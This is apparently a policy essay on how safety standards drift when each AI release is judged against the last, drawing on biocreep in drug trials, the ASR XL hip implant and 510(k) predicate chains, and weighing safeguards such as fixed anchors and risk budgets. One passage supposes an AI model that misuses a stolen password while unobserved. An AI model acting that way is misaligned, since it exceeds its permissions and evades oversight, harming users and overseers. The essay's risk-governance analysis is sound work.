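Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, used computer simulations to estimate how often a series of ten non-inferiority trials would approve an ineffective drug (one with almost no benefit) or a harmful one. Each series began with an effective drug. Patients on placebo suffered the bad outcome at 1.5 times the rate of patients taking it. Each trial then tested a new drug, which passed if the trial showed that it kept at least half the benefit of the current standard drug. They ran 1,000 series for each set of assumptions.

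| Assumption | Series that approved an ineffective drug | Series that approved a harmful drug |
|---|---|---|
| Each drug works equally well in every trial | 0 to 6.0% | 0 to 1.0% |
| The share of patients who can benefit varies at random | 0 to 13.3% | 0 to 3.1% |
| That share falls steadily from 95% to 45% | 0 to 16.3% | 0 to 4.9% |

The ranges cover different assumptions about the quality of the new drugs and the size of the trials. When drugs worked equally well in every trial, biocreep was rare, and the quality of the standard drug tended to go up and down instead of falling steadily. Larger trials nearly eliminated biocreep, but they helped much less when the share of patients who could benefit was falling, because a large trial measures the difference between two drugs precisely even if both have stopped working for many patients.

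Two other results matter for AI. When the analysis ignored uncertainty about how well the old drug worked, as many as 48% of series led to the approval of an ineffective drug. Drift also depended on what companies aimed for. In one setting, no series led to the approval of an ineffective drug when the average quality of new drugs stayed fixed, but 23% did when companies aimed each new drug slightly below the current standard.

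The simulations assume that an old drug's benefit at approval is a good guide to its benefit now. The equivalent assumption for AI can easily be wrong. Suppose Larch 1's safeguards stop 95% of attempted misuse when its developer first accepts the risk. A year later, after attackers have shared their jailbreaks, the same safeguards stop only 80%. If Larch 2 matches Larch 1's weakened safeguards, it lets through 20% of attempts, four times the share the developer originally accepted.

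#### What happened in real trials

Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. In trials where the outcome was success or failure, a typical margin allowed the new treatment's success rate to be up to 10 percentage points lower than the old one's. They calculated that if 69% of the new treatments entering trials were worse than the old ones, a treatment that passed the median trial would still have a 56% chance of being worse.

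But actual treatments seem to have been better than that. Gladstone and Vach cite two reviews that found an average difference close to zero between new and old treatments. One was their own earlier work on registered trials, *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (Beryl and Vach, 2011). It had results for 63 completed trials and concluded that a decline was "not imminent, at least on average".

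The margins were loose enough to allow drift, but companies mostly didn't use them to sell worse drugs. Treatments in one field could still get worse even if the average across medicine doesn't. Gladstone and Vach found that protection was weakest in psychiatry and diabetes, and stronger in trials that counted deaths. In cardiology, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* raises the concern about coronary stents and heart valves, where some trials allowed the new device's rate of bad outcomes to be more than 50% higher than the comparison treatment's. If companies test each generation only against the one before, each can be somewhat worse than the last and still pass.

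The average is probably reassuring because drug companies gain from selling better drugs. AI developers have a similar reason to reduce everyday errors, because customers notice them. They have less commercial reason to reduce the help a model gives to criminals, since paying customers may never see the difference. The drug evidence is therefore more reassuring about everyday errors than about misuse.

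### A hip implant and its 95 predecessors

Most medical devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k). The manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to a legally marketed one, known as the predicate, rather than prove from scratch that it is safe. The predicate may have entered the market the same way, and so on back to devices sold before the law changed in 1976.

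In 2008 the FDA cleared the ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant made by DePuy, without a clinical study. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the implant's predicates back more than five decades, through 95 devices. Congress had intended high-risk devices to go through full approval, which requires clinical data, but a transitional exception still allowed hips of this kind to use the 510(k) route in December 2012.

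By 2010 the joint registry for England and Wales was reporting that about 13% of patients with the implant had needed another operation within five years, more than four times the rate for all hip replacements. DePuy recalled the implant worldwide that year. According to *Living with a recalled implant*, about 93,000 people had received an ASR hip, either the full replacement or a related version that resurfaces the joint. Some had high levels of cobalt and chromium in their bodies or damaged tissue around the implant.

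Part of the problem was how DePuy combined earlier designs, although the case is often described as one of gradual drift. Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, explain that the ASR XL combined three features and that DePuy compared them with different predicates. They describe those earlier devices as safe, based on clinical trials and use, whereas Ardaugh and colleagues stress that many 510(k) predicates had never been assessed for safety. On either account, DePuy did not have to test the new combination in patients before selling it.

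An AI developer could make the same mistake without any ratcheting. It might compare Larch 2's memory with one earlier product, its use of outside tools with another and its ability to work alone with a third. Each feature could have a good record on its own, yet a model with all three might remember a stolen password and use it while nobody was watching.

Lefkovich and Rothenberg use "predicate creep" to describe a chain of small technical changes that ends in a very different device. They applied the idea to the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009. The comparisons behind that clearance go back through 50 devices in 15 product categories, including surgical gauze and operating tables. The technology changed a lot over that series of comparisons, but that doesn't mean the risk rose.

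#### References that had already failed

A manufacturer can use a recalled device as a predicate unless the FDA itself removed the device from the market or a court ruled against it. Redberg complained about this to UCSF (2013). Manufacturers have used recalled predicates for surgical meshes as well as hips. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr traced 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015 and linked 16% of them to recalled predicates.

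*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) measured how often such descendants undergo the most serious class of recall, which involves a high probability of serious injury or death. Devices whose predicates had been through such a recall were 6.4 times as likely to have one themselves as devices with comparable predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4). Poor quality control at one manufacturer could explain both recalls, so the figure doesn't prove that the comparison caused the harm, but it is still a strong reason to distrust a reference with a bad record.

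#### How common device failures are

*Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) covers 48,376 devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) route from 2008 to 2023. About 11% were recalled at least once. Many recalls are minor. For example, one laser company recalled two machines because a label lacked the word "DANGER". Among the 3,194 plastic surgery devices, only 0.3% had a recall of the most serious class.

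Dhawan and colleagues also cite a study in which devices with full approval had 2.7 times the recall rate of 510(k) devices. Full approval covers the riskiest products, such as pacemakers, so the higher rate isn't evidence that full approval is worse. But it is a reason not to treat the hip implant as typical of devices cleared by comparison with earlier ones.

None of these figures directly measures drift, which would require the failure rate of every generation in a chain. Most of that data does not exist. A fair reading is that most chains do not end in disaster, but that when one does, thousands of people may be using the product before anyone notices. The rarity of disasters would be less reassuring for AI, because one bad release could do far more damage than one bad implant.

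### When comparison pushes risk down

Comparing each release with the last doesn't have to raise risk. Suppose the original model has a risk of 100, in any units, and the developer measures every later model's risk perfectly.

| Rule for each new release | Highest possible risk after ten releases |
|---|---|
| No more dangerous than the most dangerous rival | no fixed ceiling |
| At most 5% worse than the last release | 163 |
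| At most 5% worse than the original | 105 |
| No worse than the last release | 100, or less after any improvement |
| No worse than the best model so far from any developer | the lowest risk anyone has reached |
| At least 5% better than the last release | 60 |

A rule of "no worse than the last release" pushes risk down because it makes every improvement permanent. If the third release reduces the risk from 100 to 80, the fourth cannot raise it back to 90. Risk can drift upwards only if the rule allows a margin, the risk is measured wrongly, or developers are free to choose a bad reference.

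Using the best current practice as the reference pushes risk down the most. If one developer finds a way to stop its model from exceeding its instructions, that raises the standard for all the others. French law similarly requires a new metro to take account of developments since its reference system was designed. For main-line railways, the European Commission describes the aim as maintaining a high level of safety and improving it where necessary and reasonably practicable.

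Such a rule can become too strict, partly through chance. Suppose developers test five equally good models on 1,000 prompts each, and each model fails 1% of the time on average. The best of the five will typically fail only about 6 times instead of 10. An equally good sixth model will probably fail more often than that and miss the standard. Developers can reduce this problem by retesting the reference model alongside each new model instead of relying on its old score.

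It can also be hard to say which model is best, because one may refuse dangerous requests more often while another is more honest about its mistakes. If a new release has to match the best result on every measure, perhaps nobody can release anything. Developers would also have to know how well their rivals' secret safeguards work.

#### Newest or longest proven

In 2018 the FDA proposed raising standards by steering manufacturers towards more recent predicates, so that they would compare new devices with modern technology. It also considered publishing a list of devices that relied on older predicates, starting with those more than ten years old.

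FDA's draft *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification* (2023) explains why the agency changed its mind. An old implant may have years of evidence on how it performs in patients, which a new one can't have. For devices with software, a recent predicate may be better because it has modern security features. MedTech Dive reports on a study that supports part of this reasoning. It found that manufacturers that cited older predicates were less likely to have to recall the new device.

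The draft therefore recommends choosing predicates by their quality. The FDA should have cleared the predicate using well-established methods, and the device should perform at least as well as expected, with no unresolved safety problems and no recall caused by its design. These recommendations are not binding, and an FDA agenda lists the guidance as still under development.

As with software, the newest frontier model usually has the best protection against known jailbreaks, but as with implants, its developer has had the least time to discover slow or hidden harm. A developer could use the newest safeguards as the standard for resisting attacks, and the model with the longest record as the standard for how often users come to harm.

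### Safeguards against drift

Five safeguards could limit this growth, but they stop different parts of it.

| Safeguard | Small worsening at each release | Choice of a bad reference | Growth in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed anchor as well as the last model | stops it | stops it, if the anchor is sound | only if the anchor is a total |
| A cumulative review of small changes | detects it | may detect it | only if growth counts as a change |
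| A reference must still qualify today | little effect | stops the worst choices | no effect |
| A budget for total risk | stops it at the limit | stops it at the limit | stops it at the limit |
| A limit on the pace of capability growth | may slow it | may slow it | no effect |

#### A fixed anchor

A developer could require each release to be at most 5% riskier than the last and at most 10% riskier than the original. Two successive 5% increases would compound to 10.25%, so the second release would fail the 10% limit. Comparing each release with the last would still help find new faults, and comparing it with the original would limit the total increase in risk.

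*A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends a similar safeguard against biocreep. When researchers compare a new drug with an existing one, they should base the margin partly on the trials that first tested the existing drug against a placebo. This safeguard depends on the accuracy of those early trials, though. In Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, ineffective drugs passed more often when the first trial had overestimated the first drug's benefit.

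AI developers have an advantage over drug researchers because they can store an old model and test it again years later. But the old model's safeguards will fail more often against new jailbreaks than they did in tests at release, so comparing a new model only with the later result would lower the standard. The developer should hold the new model to the lower of the old model's two failure rates, the one recorded at release and the one measured today.

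A company can run such a scheme alone, but it can then quietly replace the anchor when keeping it becomes inconvenient. A government tester such as the UK AI Security Institute could instead store the model, the tests and the original results. The Frontier Model Forum objects that a fixed standard may put a developer at a disadvantage if its rivals have weaker safeguards, and that developers may be unable to maintain one without common standards across the industry. It suggests that companies could instead promise to be at least as strict as current industry practice, and share enough information to make that possible. That would help a company keep up with its rivals, but it wouldn't stop the industry as a whole from becoming laxer.

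#### A cumulative review

Developers often change a model between named releases, for example by giving it new tools or training it to refuse less. A company could record each change and do a full assessment once the changes together exceed a limit, much as the rail rule on additionality requires.

Suppose the limit is a 15% increase in risk and each change raises risk by 5%. The third change takes the total increase to about 16% and triggers a review. If the reviewers accept that risk and start counting again from there, three more changes will trigger a second review at 34% above the original level, and a third review will come at 55%. The reviews prevent drift only if the reviewers also compare the model's risk with the original level.

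The company would have to keep the record, since nobody else knows every change. An outside auditor should check it, because rail companies classified almost all their changes as not significant and often gave poor reasons or none. The auditor would need to see the changes the company left out of the count as well as those it included.

#### A reference that must still qualify

If American device law adopted this rail condition, many recalled predicates would be excluded. The condition might not have stopped the ASR XL, because authorities must know about a fault before they can reject a reference. An Australian registry first reported the implant's high rate of repeat operations in September 2008, two months after the FDA cleared it.

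For AI, the nearest equivalent is to ask whether the developer would release the old model today. That is easy to check, but the company would be judging its own past decision, and if it admitted that a model no longer qualifies, people would ask why it is still selling it. The EU's AI Office is better placed to judge this, because it already receives the reports that the Code's safe reference models depend on. In the United States, a regulator could do so if Congress passed a law requiring approval before release.

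The condition also depends on today's standard being at least as strict as the original. If the authority has become more tolerant, an unsafe reference will still qualify.

#### A budget for total risk

Only a limit on the total number of serious errors deals directly with growth in use. Suppose Larch 2's developer is allowed 1,000 serious errors a day. At 2 errors per 10,000 tasks, the model can handle five million tasks a day. To serve the ten million it expects, the developer has to reduce the error rate to 1 per 10,000. A limit on the total therefore gives the developer a commercial reason to make the model safer as use grows, which a limit on the error rate alone does not.

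A company can set a risk budget for its own products, but not for the whole industry. If the budget for all developers were 1,000 errors a day, two developers could have 500 each. If a third entered the market, someone would have to reduce the existing shares, refuse the newcomer or raise the total. A legislature would have to set the total, and a regulator would have to divide it.

A budget also works only if someone can measure the harms it covers. Suppose a government capped the added risk of a catastrophe from all AI models together at 1 in 10,000 a year, and divided it equally among 20 models. Each would get 1 in 200,000 a year, and no current test could show whether a model was above or below that. European rail law has a small version of such a budget. It caps the total of all broadly acceptable risks, which engineers can at least estimate for a train.

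#### A limit on the pace

Under the draft SAFE AI Act, CAISI could limit how fast capabilities grow. A government could enforce such a limit where a single company could not, because a company that slowed down alone would fall behind.

The limit would have to apply to the total increase over a period of time, rather than only to each release. If the rule allowed a 5% increase per release, a company that released a model every month could reach an 80% increase in a year (1.05¹² ≈ 1.80). The regulator would also have to count models that companies use only internally. Otherwise a company could develop far more capable systems in private and release them in small steps.

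A pace limit doesn't set a final level of risk, so it can only delay the growth. The delay is valuable if defenders use it. Suppose attackers' ability to find security flaws grows by 30% a year and defenders' ability to fix them by 20%. After five years, the attackers' advantage has grown by about half (1.3⁵ ÷ 1.2⁵ ≈ 1.49). If the limit slows the attackers to 20%, their advantage stays the same. If the limit slows them only to 25%, their advantage still grows by about 23% over the five years, and the regulator will need another rule for deciding when a model is too dangerous to release.
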